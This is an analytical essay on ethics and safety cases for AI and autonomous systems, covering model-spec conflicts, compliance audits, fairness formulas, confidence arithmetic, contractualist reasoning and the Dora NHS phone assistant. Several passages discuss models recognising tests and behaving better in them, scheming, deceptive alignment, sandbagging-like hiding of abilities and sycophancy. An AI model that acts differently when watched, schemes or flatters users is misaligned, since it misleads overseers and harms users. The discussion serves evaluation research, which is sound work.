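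| A user wants a fictional speech in favour of slavery | State clearly that such abuses are wrong | Help with creative work without imposing a view |
| A program needs the translation of a false sentence | Return only the translation | Point out false premises |
| A mother describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to say she is not a bad mother | Politeness is allowed where it protects a user's self-image | Do not flatter users |

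The last example is weaker than the others. The politeness rule only gives permission, so a model that declined to reassure the mother would break neither rule. The guidance is still confusing, but the example does not seem to meet the researchers' requirement that no reply can satisfy both rules.

Requiring this evidence greatly reduced false alarms. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the whole document and simply asked for inconsistencies, it reported 16, and the reviewers rejected all of them. When they used the same groups of rules without requiring the evidence, it reported 221, of which three were valid. They sent the five accepted inconsistencies to OpenAI, whose staff responded positively and began internal discussions.

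The 405 rules may contain more than the five inconsistencies found, because a language model can overlook conflicts. A solver, by contrast, can prove that a small set of formal rules contains no conflict of a given kind. The five do not include the tension between trusting users and avoiding danger, which Zhang and colleagues found in the earlier version. Careful drafting could remove some of the conflicts, for instance by stating which rule has priority when a user wants code to stay unchanged and also to work. Writing a rule for when to trust a stranger's account of his research would be harder.

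### How closely models follow the documents

Even a perfectly consistent document would only state how a developer intends its models to behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited how far 16 models from six developers comply with such documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec. In this main comparison, the same model wrote and judged the replies, so a model that misunderstood a principle might make the same mistake in both.

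In March 2026, OpenAI's Guo and Wolfe reported rates of compliance with the company's Model Spec of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader. The older models were at some disadvantage because OpenAI had revised the Model Spec since training them. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the tests do not reflect how important each rule is or how often it applies.

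An ethics case usually needs evidence about one particular principle, but these tests provide little evidence about any single clause. OpenAI used 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. If a model complied with a clause on three out of three independent prompts, its true failure rate on that clause could still be as high as 63%, by the method used earlier for robo-taxis. The prompts were also simple, everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe still want to add longer conversations, among other tests.

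### Tests that a model can recognise

Test results support a claim about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make its behaviour differ even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Test prompts may be tidier or more dramatic than real messages, and training may have rewarded especially careful answers to such prompts.

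Suppose a company holds 10,000 test conversations with its chatbot and finds no manipulation. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the company can be fairly confident that the rate of manipulation in real use is below 3 in 10,000. But if the chatbot recognises 9,000 of the conversations as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 are informative, and the rate in real use could be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the chatbot recognises every test, the company has learned nothing about real use, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not help.

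Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). The researchers trained a model to recall and reason about written safety rules before answering, and reported that the rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. The training may have made the model more honest, or it may have made the model better at noticing tests of its honesty, which would also lower the measured rate. To tell the two apart, researchers can vary how obvious a test is and see whether behaviour gets worse as the test becomes more realistic.

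Another approach is to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. Feakins and colleagues include this in their sketch of a safety case. The sketch is a pattern for developers to complete, so it leaves blank the percentage of examples that showed such signs.

### An example: a chatbot that does not manipulate its users

A company might want to claim that its chatbot does not manipulate its users. It would have to define manipulation in a context box, perhaps as changing people's beliefs or choices by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their judgement. Under this definition, the chatbot could still persuade a smoker to quit by giving good reasons. It would be harder to classify a chatbot that tells a user who is about to log off that it will miss them.

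The table divides the claim into six sub-claims. The evidence mainly concerns OpenAI, and the wording of the sub-claims is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence available in 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's instructions clearly rule out manipulation | The Model Spec includes rules against flattery and against having an agenda | Xie and colleagues found unclear guidance on reassurance |
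| The chatbot does not deceive users about the world or itself | OpenAI's compliance tests cover honesty | The March results predate the new section on capabilities and limits |
| It does not encourage harmful choices by flattering users | OpenAI's tests cover the rule against flattery | The prompts are few and simple |
| It does not steer users for somebody else's benefit | Judges can check single replies for a hidden agenda | A slight bias towards a sponsor may be visible only across thousands of replies |
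| It does not exploit loneliness or distress | OpenAI has added guidance on delusions, mania, real-world relationships and teenagers | Guidance is evidence of intent, and dependence may take months to develop |
| It behaves the same way outside tests and after updates | Developers can vary the realism of tests and repeat them for each version | Undetected recognition of tests would weaken all the behavioural evidence above |

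The evidence is strongest for the first sub-claim, because anyone can read the Model Spec, and weakest for the effects on people over time. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world, according to the Future of Life Institute. To learn whether the section makes a difference, a company would have to follow users over time. For example, it could randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the chatbot for three months and compare how often they saw friends or changed important decisions. Asking them whether the chatbot had manipulated them would not be enough, because manipulated people may not know it.

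Training can also cause the behaviour that the company wants to exclude. Many developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Feakins and colleagues give an example in which a developer uses such ratings to make a model refuse requests for help with weapons. The person responsible for the risk may accept an increase in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. In an argument about weapons alone, the change would be an improvement, but the table above would also have to include the effect on a lonely user whose delusions the chatbot now confirms.

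Scale affects how the company should word its top claim. If people held 50 million conversations a day with the chatbot, one manipulative conversation in 100,000 would mean 500 every day. The company could not truthfully claim that the chatbot never manipulates anyone. It could claim a rate below a stated limit, but it would have to justify that limit to the people in those 500 conversations. Tests of a few thousand conversations also could not establish a rate that low.

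The claim also covers only the company's own chatbot. A retailer might build a sales assistant on the same model and instruct it to tell customers that an offer is about to end. The developer's evidence would be relevant, but the retailer would need to test the assistant with those instructions and make a separate argument that this use is acceptable.

### Catastrophe, or ethics as a whole?

Most of the existing safety cases for the most capable models, known as frontier models, do not deal with this kind of harm. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a structure for arguing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe, by which they meant thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A developer can make four kinds of argument:

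- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls would prevent it from doing so.
- It is trustworthy, so it would not do so even if it could.
- A credible AI adviser judges that it is safe.

Marie Buhl and colleagues consider a wider range of dangers, including help making weapons, but also focus on what a model can do. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have built on Clymer and colleagues' work to sketch cases about cyberattacks and control. A developer could complete an argument of this kind without showing that the model benefits anyone, distributes its benefits fairly or respects people's autonomy.

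In the BIG argument, Habli and colleagues put ethics at the top, system safety in the middle and models at the bottom. For general-purpose models, they redrew Clymer and colleagues' structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and used it as the lowest module. The module's claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, and whoever writes the argument has to define "unacceptable".

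Habli and colleagues' main reason for this order is that harm depends on context. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen leads to harm only if somebody wants to use the pathogen and has the means to do it. They accept that some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight. Developers should establish with high confidence that a model does not behave in these ways, and then assess the remaining risks once they know how people will use it.

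This works well for the hospital's advice service. The hospital can argue at the top that the service is fair to patients, describe in the middle how nurses check urgent cases, and use the supplier's tests at the bottom. The structure is harder to apply to a chatbot that anyone can use for anything, because its developer has no single use to put at the top. Habli and colleagues illustrate the general-purpose module with a government test of whether people could get around Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, but they do not connect that test to a completed ethical argument about any particular use.

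Feakins and colleagues criticise cases written at release, including the kind Clymer and colleagues propose, which covers a fixed "deployment window". They want the argument to cover training as well. To reduce the danger of chemical or biological weapons, for example, a company could remove relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse, restrict access at release and monitor use afterwards. Each step would need its own evidence.

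They observe that misalignment can also cause harm short of catastrophe, for instance when sycophancy reinforces bias or damages a user's mental health. They ask who should decide which harms a safety case must cover. Yet the top claim in their example is only that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the example covers weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. A developer could follow their advice to start early and still never consider whether its chatbot manipulates people.

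Supporters of narrow cases can reply that catastrophe deserves priority because a company cannot undo an epidemic, whereas it can correct an unfair booking tool after patients complain. A single narrow argument can also cover all of a model's uses without listing them. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, that remains true whether it is tutoring a child or advising a hospital. Experts can also agree more easily on what counts as a mass-casualty attack than on what counts as undue influence.

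This is a good reason to write the narrow case first, and to write it even if nobody can yet write the broader one. But it doesn't justify treating the narrow case as evidence that a model is ethically acceptable, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe could still flatter millions of people into bad decisions.

The narrow claim may also become harder to defend as models improve. While a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that it cannot cause the harm, and support this with tests in which experts try their hardest to make it succeed. Once the model has the ability, the developer has to argue that controls will hold or that the model will not use the ability. For the second argument, the developer needs evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which is also missing from the argument about manipulation.

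## Whether true sub-claims add up to an acceptable system

An operator could have good evidence for every sub-claim in its ethics case and still be wrong about the top claim. Some of the sub-claims may be incompatible, small doubts about each may add up to a large doubt that they are all true, and the moral reasoning from the sub-claims to the top claim may be mistaken.

### Fairness claims that cannot all be true

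The hospital's booking tool flags patients for double-booking if it predicts that they will miss their appointments, so a patient it wrongly flags may have to wait. The managers want to claim that a flag is equally reliable for every group of patients, and that patients who keep their appointments are equally likely to be flagged in every group. Both claims sound fair, but usually they cannot both be true.

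Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that connects the relevant quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the booking example, the terms have these meanings:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who miss their appointments.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who do miss them.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of absent patients whom the tool failed to flag.
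- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of patients who attend but whom the tool had flagged.

The formula follows from counting flags. In a group of *N* patients, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) patients who attend gives the false positive rate. The table shows the results for two groups of 1,000 patients with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

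| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss their appointments | 500 | 200 |
| Miss them, and the tool flagged them | 400 | 160 |
| Attend | 500 | 800 |
| Attend, but the tool flagged them | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but a patient in group A who keeps her appointment is four times as likely to share her slot as one in the other group. The hospital could reduce group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the group's flags 80% reliable, but the tool would then fail to flag 80% of the appointments that the group's patients miss.

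The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool makes no mistakes. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, a perfect predictor has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Real tools seldom meet either condition. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score whose predictions of reoffending are equally reliable for both groups must have unequal error rates.

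Using a different cut-off for each group changes which claim is false. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which the base rates are 50% and 30%, and a given score means the same probability in both groups. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and brings the false negative rates close together. But Chouldechova's formula implies that only about 54% of the second group's flags would then be correct, compared with 73% of the first group's. If the hospital did this, two patients who each had a 40% chance of missing an appointment would be treated differently because of their group. The change would also make the error rates equal by inconveniencing more people in the second group, without helping anyone in the first.

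No test can settle which claim belongs in the argument, because the managers, the patients and an auditor could accept every number in the table and still disagree. A reliable patient in group A may care most about her chance of having to wait, while the clinic may want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. A lower false positive rate also does not always mean that a group is better off. If 1,000 more patients who always attend joined group A, and the tool flagged none of them, the rate would fall from 20% to under 7%, but the same 100 people would still share their slots.

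People who discuss the tool can ask why half of group A miss their appointments, as well as vote for one of the measures. If the reason is an unreliable bus service, the clinic could offer flagged patients a lift or a different time instead of giving their slots away. A wrongly flagged patient would then get one unnecessary telephone call, and the difference between 20% and 5% would matter much less. If the lifts reduced missed appointments in group A to 20%, the two fairness claims could both be true. Habli and colleagues expect trade-offs between ethical principles to be common, and want the argument to set out how affected people or their representatives may come to understand and accept them. If a conflict remains, the managers should state which claim they have given up and why.

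Sub-claims can also conflict because they depend on incompatible assumptions. For example, a robo-taxi company can't support its privacy claim by deleting all footage after a day if it supports its fairness claim by studying six months of footage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, notes similarly that separately verified components may not form a trustworthy system if their assumptions are incompatible. Someone therefore has to compare the assumptions across the whole case.

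### How small doubts accumulate

Suppose a top claim needs ten sub-claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, her confidence that all ten are true should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If she doesn't know how they are related, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is lowest if no two sub-claims can be false together, because the ten 5% chances of error then add up to a 50% chance that one is false. It is highest if the sub-claims are either all true or all false.

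Confidence in a claim is different from any probability stated in the claim. A robo-taxi company might claim that its cars fail to stop for fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and a reviewer might be 90% confident in this claim. Testing the cars with more pedestrians can reduce some of her doubt, but she may also wonder whether the test streets were typical or the labels were correct.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this arithmetic to part of a draft safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its system offline within seven days. It depended on seven components, including claims about how quickly the developer would notice the attack and respond. Multiplying invented confidence levels of 60% to 90% for the components gave overall confidence of about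 17%, and the guaranteed minimum was zero. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, and the seven components were only a fraction of the whole case.

The calculation can also penalise thoroughness, because each extra sub-claim lowers the result unless it is certain. A robo-taxi company could raise its overall figure, and so make its case look stronger, just by deleting its claims about the miners who supply its metals.

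### Whether to put numbers on an argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They developed Assurance 2.0, a strict method of writing and challenging assurance cases, and now think that the right calculation depends on why an argument has several sub-claims:

- **Every sub-claim is necessary.** Multiplying the confidence levels is suitable if the sub-claims are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby think the response to a cyberattack is a case of this kind.
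- **Different evidence supports the same conclusion.** Here they multiply the doubts. If one method leaves 5% doubt and an independent method leaves 10%, the combined doubt is 0.5%.
- **Each sub-claim covers a separate part of the problem.** They take an average, weighted by how much of the total concern each part represents. If the parts represent 60%, 30% and 10% of the concern, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.

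Averaging confidence across the sub-claims of an ethics case can hide a weak claim about a small group. Suppose a company is 95% confident that its taxis are safe for most pedestrians but only 40% confident that they are safe for wheelchair users, and it gives the second claim a weight of 1%. The weighted average is still over 94%. If the top claim is that the service is acceptable to everyone affected, the claim about wheelchair users is necessary, and a high average doesn't make up for low confidence in it.

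A NASA study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found little evidence that such calculations are trustworthy. They constructed examples of this kind to criticise earlier methods. In another example, two sub-claims with confidence levels of 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. Dividing the stronger sub-claim into ten smaller ones, each also held at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.

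Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method uses numbers only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. A reviewer would not accept a claim in which she had very little confidence, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average. They also consider the example of the ten smaller claims contrived, because an argument normally divides at natural points and confidence in a smaller piece of evidence would be lower. This answer suits a machine with distinct parts better than a population, because a company can divide pedestrians by age, disability, neighbourhood or all three, and its choice of groups could change the average.

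People also disagree about whether the numbers help decision-makers, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example on each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a disastrous decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Few practitioners in the surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby cite showed much enthusiasm for numerical methods.

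A rough number can still help a reviewer consider what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose a robo-taxi company's argument implies two serious injuries a year, but a reviewer thinks there would be 20 if the argument were wrong. If she is 90% confident in the argument, she should expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 injuries a year. The company's figure of two leaves out the possibility that its argument is wrong. But her estimates of 90% and 20 are judgements, so 3.8 is only a rough estimate.

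Authors can also explain in words why readers should trust the evidence. Some write a separate confidence argument, as Porter and colleagues do for their choice of ethical principles. If the main argument includes the claim that the taxis recognise wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians, the confidence argument would cover why the test images were representative and the labels accurate. This keeps the main argument short, but it also puts many of the reasons for doubt in a document that a busy council may never read.

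### Searching for defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, people look for reasons to doubt a case before they calculate confidence in it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, recommends that they write counterclaims and even whole counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. A claim that robo-taxis are as safe for wheelchair users as for other pedestrians could face all three kinds:

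- A **rebutting** defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as records of several taxis that nearly hit wheelchair users.
- An **undermining** defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the fact that every test took place on a dry track.
- An **undercutting** defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. The taxis may recognise everyone equally well but not allow for the extra time that some wheelchair users need to cross.

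The authors must answer each defeater, change the system, or change the argument. Until they do, they must treat the affected claim and every claim above it as unsupported. They may leave a doubt unresolved only if they have shown that the risk from it is negligible. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to join the search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

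*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of progress called Baconian probability, in which "12|15" means that 12 of a case's 15 defeaters are resolved. The remaining three could be trivial or fatal, so two cases with the same score may deserve very different levels of trust. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For example, a company might list a dozen weak objections and answer them all. The paper recommends that a case's authors record why they included or dismissed each defeater, how serious it could be, and what they assumed when judging it. Reviewers can then reassess the defeater if an assumption changes.

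This procedure is harder to complete for ethics than for engineering. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. A further test might show whether the taxis allow enough time for a wheelchair user to cross. But if taxi drivers object that six months of retraining does not make up for a lost trade, the company may be unable to refute the objection and the drivers may be unable to prove it. Under the strict rule, the top claim would then remain unsupported indefinitely. The company might be tempted to call the disagreement a negligible doubt, which would settle the dispute in its own favour.

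### Evidence that shares an assumption

Several pieces of evidence can look stronger than they are if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose a company claims that residents find the filming of their streets tolerable. It has a survey and the results of a workshop, and thinks each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the two are independent, the chance that both are misleading is only 1%.

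But suppose the company recruited both groups from the same mailing list, and there is a 5% chance that the list leaves out the people who mind most. If it does, both results are misleading. If all the other causes of error are independent, the chance that both are misleading is about 5.3%, more than five times as high as the company thought. A third and fourth study using the same list could not reduce the chance that all the results are misleading below 5%. Asking people who are not on the list would help more than another large survey of people who are.

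The effect of a shared assumption depends on the structure of the argument. If ten sub-claims are all necessary, a shared cause of failure can make it more likely that all ten are true, because their errors tend to occur together. If several studies support one claim, a shared cause of failure weakens the combined evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that two pieces of evidence that each give 49% confidence would together give 74% if they were independent. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they cover exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they cover entirely different ones.

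Shared assumptions are easy to miss in a diagram because each piece of evidence has its own circle. Barrett and colleagues note that a single budget, team or body of research may affect several parts of a safety case. In an ethics case, the survey, the workshop and the independent review might all use the company's list of who counts as affected. Authors could find these shared assumptions by listing the people, data and definitions behind each piece of evidence and checking which appear more than once.

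### The moral premise

Even a company that was certain of all its evidence would need a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion. In Assurance 2.0, an author uses a "side-claim" to record the conditions for a step in the argument, and reviewers can examine it separately. For PRAISE, the side-claim might be that nobody affected by a service could reasonably reject it if it distributes its benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy equitably.

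Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence in the side-claim. A council that was 95% confident that the distribution was equitable, but only 70% confident that this made the service acceptable, would have 66.5% confidence in the top claim. More road tests could not raise the 70%, because the doubt behind it is about ethics.

### Large benefits to many and a serious loss to one

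Scanlon tested his theory with the case of Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room. Jones is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon compares complaints one at a time, and no viewer's disappointment is as serious as Jones's pain, so the station must rescue him however many people are watching.

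The same method is less convincing when the smaller losses are also serious. Suppose a change to the robo-taxis' software would prevent 1,000 broken arms a year but leave one more person paralysed. The person who would be paralysed has a stronger complaint than anyone with a broken arm, so comparing people one at a time would rule out the change. The result would be the same if the change prevented a million broken arms, which many people find hard to accept.

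Contractualists have offered two main replies. Scanlon argued that numbers can break a tie between equally serious complaints. If a company can save either one person or two others from the same injury, and it saves the one, the second of the two could object that the decision gave her no weight. He also considered adding less serious harms together to weigh against a more serious one, provided they are close enough to it in seriousness. On this view, a million broken arms might outweigh one case of paralysis, but no number of interrupted football matches could. Authors would still have to decide which harms are close enough, and the PRAISE template doesn't include guidance on this.

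Porter and colleagues apply the test of reasonable rejection to groups, which can hide the individual complaints that Scanlon wanted to protect. A retraining scheme might compensate taxi drivers well on average but be useless to a 63-year-old man with poor eyesight. He could reasonably object even if the company had shown that the scheme was fair to drivers as a group.

### Risks before and after the event

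Suppose robo-taxis would save each of a city's 100,000 residents ten minutes a day but add a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. Before the service starts, every resident might accept this trade, as people do when they drive to work. After a year, however, one person will probably have died as a result. If the council compares his death with the time each other resident saved, he has by far the strongest complaint.

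Judging complaints after the event would therefore forbid the service. It would also forbid most ordinary driving and flying, because somebody is almost certain to die from them eventually. Judging complaints before the event permits these activities, but the answer then depends on what people know. If the company discovers that the person killed will almost certainly be one of ten blind residents, each of them faces a risk of about 1 in 10 and has a strong reason to object. A company that never investigated could still truthfully say that, as far as it knew, everyone faced the same tiny risk.

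A contractualist could answer this by counting the risks that a careful investigation would have revealed. Scanlon thought that the probability of harm affects how much care others must take, but that a low probability does not weaken the complaint of a person who is eventually harmed. On his view, people may go ahead with a useful activity if they take reasonable precautions. The company would then have to show that it had looked for people at special risk and protected them. How much money and convenience it should sacrifice to do so is a matter of judgement.

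### People who cannot take part

A young child or a person with severe dementia may be unable to attend or follow a meeting about robo-taxis. Scanlon's test still covers them, because it depends on whether someone in their position would have good reason to object. A representative can argue on their behalf, but nobody can ask them whether the representative has done it well.

Future generations present a further problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A large change in transport affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so over a century it may affect who is born. Suppose the service causes pollution that makes life worse in 2126. Some of the people alive then would never have existed without the service, so they cannot say that it made them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

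Contractualists can reply that complaints belong to positions as well as to particular people. Whoever lives in the city in 2126 will have reasons to want clean air, and could object to a principle that let earlier residents pollute it for a small gain. This reply keeps future people in the argument, but it means that someone can have a complaint without being worse off than under the alternative. If a company compares each group only with its situation before the service existed, its matrices will have no suitable baseline for people who do not yet exist.

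### One answer or an agreement in the room?

PRAISE ends with reflective equilibrium, in which participants adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they can endorse the result. Two groups could do this equally carefully, with consistent principles and the same facts, and still reach different conclusions. Participants in one city might start with a strong conviction that nobody should film children, and accept slower taxis with fewer cameras. Participants in another might care more about preventing accidents and accept the cameras.

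Critics of reflective equilibrium object that consistency does not make starting judgements true. Participants who share a prejudice can adjust their principles to fit it. Defenders reply that every method of moral reasoning has to start somewhere, and that participants can revise any judgement when they meet a better argument. Participants can also consider competing moral theories, which philosophers call wide reflective equilibrium. This gives them more chances to notice a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

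Some decisions may have more than one acceptable answer. Two councils can choose different speed limits without either acting wrongly, because residents may reasonably want a different balance of speed and quiet. But the top claim in PRAISE is that no affected person, including those who were not at the meeting, could reasonably reject the service. The council could test this claim by giving the same matrices to a second, separately recruited panel. Disagreement between the panels would make the first panel's agreement weaker evidence for the claim, while agreement would strengthen the evidence, though less so if both panels left out the same people.

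### Other possible top claims

An author who doubts contractualism could choose a different top claim. The table compares three possibilities, using the hypothetical city in which 99,500 people each gain 1 point from robo-taxis and 500 taxi drivers each lose 100.

| Theory | Top claim | Verdict if nobody compensates the drivers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractualist | Nobody affected could reasonably reject the service | Unacceptable, because each driver loses far more than anyone else gains | Deciding which objections are reasonable |
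| Consequentialist | No available alternative has a better expected balance of benefit over harm | Better than having no service, because the city gains 49,500 points overall | Measuring different benefits and harms in one unit |
| Rights-based | The service violates nobody's rights | Acceptable if the drivers have no right to keep their customers | Deciding which rights people have, and how much risk violates them |

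Consequentialists can answer the complaint that they neglect the drivers by giving extra weight to losses suffered by people who are already badly off, and enough extra weight would change their verdict. A rights-based case might rule out secretly recording pedestrians even if the footage made people safer on average, but it would not show that the service benefited anyone. An author could use the same evidence about injuries, incomes and filming for any of these top claims, but would need a different strategy to connect it to each one.

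Sometimes a change to the service can satisfy all three. If the people who gain each gave up about half a point, they could make up the drivers' losses in full and still be better off. This works only if the points represent something people can transfer, like money. Nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian this way, so a council weighing such a death against a benefit to the whole city must decide which top claim it wants the operator to defend.

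## What ethical arguments have achieved in practice and what regulators ask for

An ethics case that cannot prove its top claim could still be useful if writing it leads an organisation to find and fix a problem. The fullest published evidence on this concerns Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to Dora in what they describe as the pattern's first case study on a real AI system.

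### The Dora workshops

The company Ufonia designed Dora to take over clinicians' routine calls to patients. Dora's best-established use is the check-up after a cataract operation. It rings the patient's landline or mobile, asks questions, interprets the spoken answers and recommends whether the patient needs to talk to a clinician. Ufonia checks the calls and returns the results to the hospital, which arranges any further appointments. By 2023, 12 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, had commissioned the service.

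Kaas and colleagues worked through the PRAISE template in four workshops. They covered benefits, harms and autonomy first, then transparency, and finally justice. In the transparency workshop, they looked for unstated assumptions behind their earlier claims and gathered what evidence they could.

The participants were the six authors. Three worked for Ufonia and three for the University of York, where Habli and Porter had helped to devise PRAISE, so the group had a stake in both the product and the method. Patient representatives, frontline clinicians, hospital managers and regulators were to join later.

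The group could draw on several earlier studies of Dora.

| Study | Result | Questions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an eye doctor who did not know Dora's decision | Sensitivity 94%, specificity 86% | The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 85% to 98% |
| Review of 1,015 consecutive calls | 742 patients completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed a clinician's appointment | Why 273 patients did not complete it |
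| Survey of 170 patients with an average age of 76 | Median score of 9 out of 10 for willingness to recommend Dora | How patients who cannot use Dora feel about it |
| Cost comparison of 97 standard follow-ups and 92 by Dora | A saving of about £2,550 | Whether staff used the time they saved in ways that helped them |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a problem whom Dora refers to a clinician, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it clears. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a problem that an eye doctor would want to follow up. At these rates, Dora would refer 94 of them and miss six. It would also refer 126 of the other 900, so more than half of its referrals would be unnecessary. Given the uncertainty about sensitivity, it could plausibly miss between two and 15 patients.

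The 445 patients who needed no appointment were 60% of those who completed the call and 44% of everyone Dora rang. Both figures measure how much work Dora saves. An ethics case would also need information about who the 273 people who did not complete the call were, because patients who are deaf, confused or wary of strangers may be more likely to hang up.

### What the workshops found

Kaas and colleagues found good support for the claims that Dora produces savings for hospitals and is convenient for patients. Patients do not have to travel, and some had said that using a machine spared them human prejudice. Even patients who cannot use Dora, such as those who speak no English, might benefit indirectly. Kaas and colleagues report that at one hospital the average time to a cataract follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three or four after Dora was introduced.

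The benefits for clinicians were much less certain. Dora could free them from repetitive calls and give them time for work that uses more of their training. But if it handles all the easy patients, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner, and trainees may lose the routine conversations from which they learn. The outcome depends on the workplace, for example on whether a department uses the saved hours for training or for seeing more patients. None of the studies in the table measured the effects on clinicians.

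On autonomy, the group considered patients and clinicians separately.

| The use of Dora should | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Not unduly nudge people | Some change the way they speak during the call | Uncertain; Dora might affect how they interpret patients' data |
| Not deceive people | No deception found | No deception found |
| Respond to the facts that matter | It does, because developers built it around the relevant clinical signs | The same |
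| Allow informed consent | Limited; patients imply consent by taking the call and staying on the line | Individual clinicians generally cannot consent, because the hospital decides |
| Allow people to intervene | They can hang up | They can intervene before the calls start, but much less afterwards |

The last row involves a trade-off between saving work and supervising calls. Dora can ring 80 patients on a clinic's list at the same time, which saves a great deal of work. No clinician could listen to 80 calls at once and step in when one went wrong, and requiring someone to listen to every call would remove most of the saving.

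The group could not decide whether these constraints were "undue", which Porter and colleagues had left undefined in the template. Kaas and colleagues point out that clinicians in a public health service already follow many procedures set by their department, region or country. If "undue" means unusual for the setting, Dora may be acceptable. But PRAISE takes existing inequalities into account, which gives people who already have little say a stronger claim to protection against losing more.

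This uncertainty affected the justice workshop. PRAISE forbids three combinations of roles, one of which is bearing risk while having one's autonomy unduly constrained. The group reported that no forbidden combination clearly arose, but only by assuming that the constraints were not undue. An earlier part of the argument had left that question open, and the group assumed an answer at the step where PRAISE could have counted against using Dora. Dora was also already in routine use, so a negative answer would have meant withdrawing a service that hospitals relied on.

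The group excluded environmental damage to keep the study manageable. Porter and colleagues had warned against such restrictions, but the group at least stated the omission, so a later team can correct it.

### How clinicians could take the blame

The most useful finding was about responsibility. Suppose Dora clears a patient who mentioned flashing lights, a possible sign of a detached retina, and he loses the sight in one eye. Ufonia built Dora and the hospital chose it, but the patient's record names the clinician in charge of his care. She did not hear the call, may not understand how Dora reached its recommendation, and had no say in whether to use it. Yet she is the person the patient knows and the one an investigator can most easily question.

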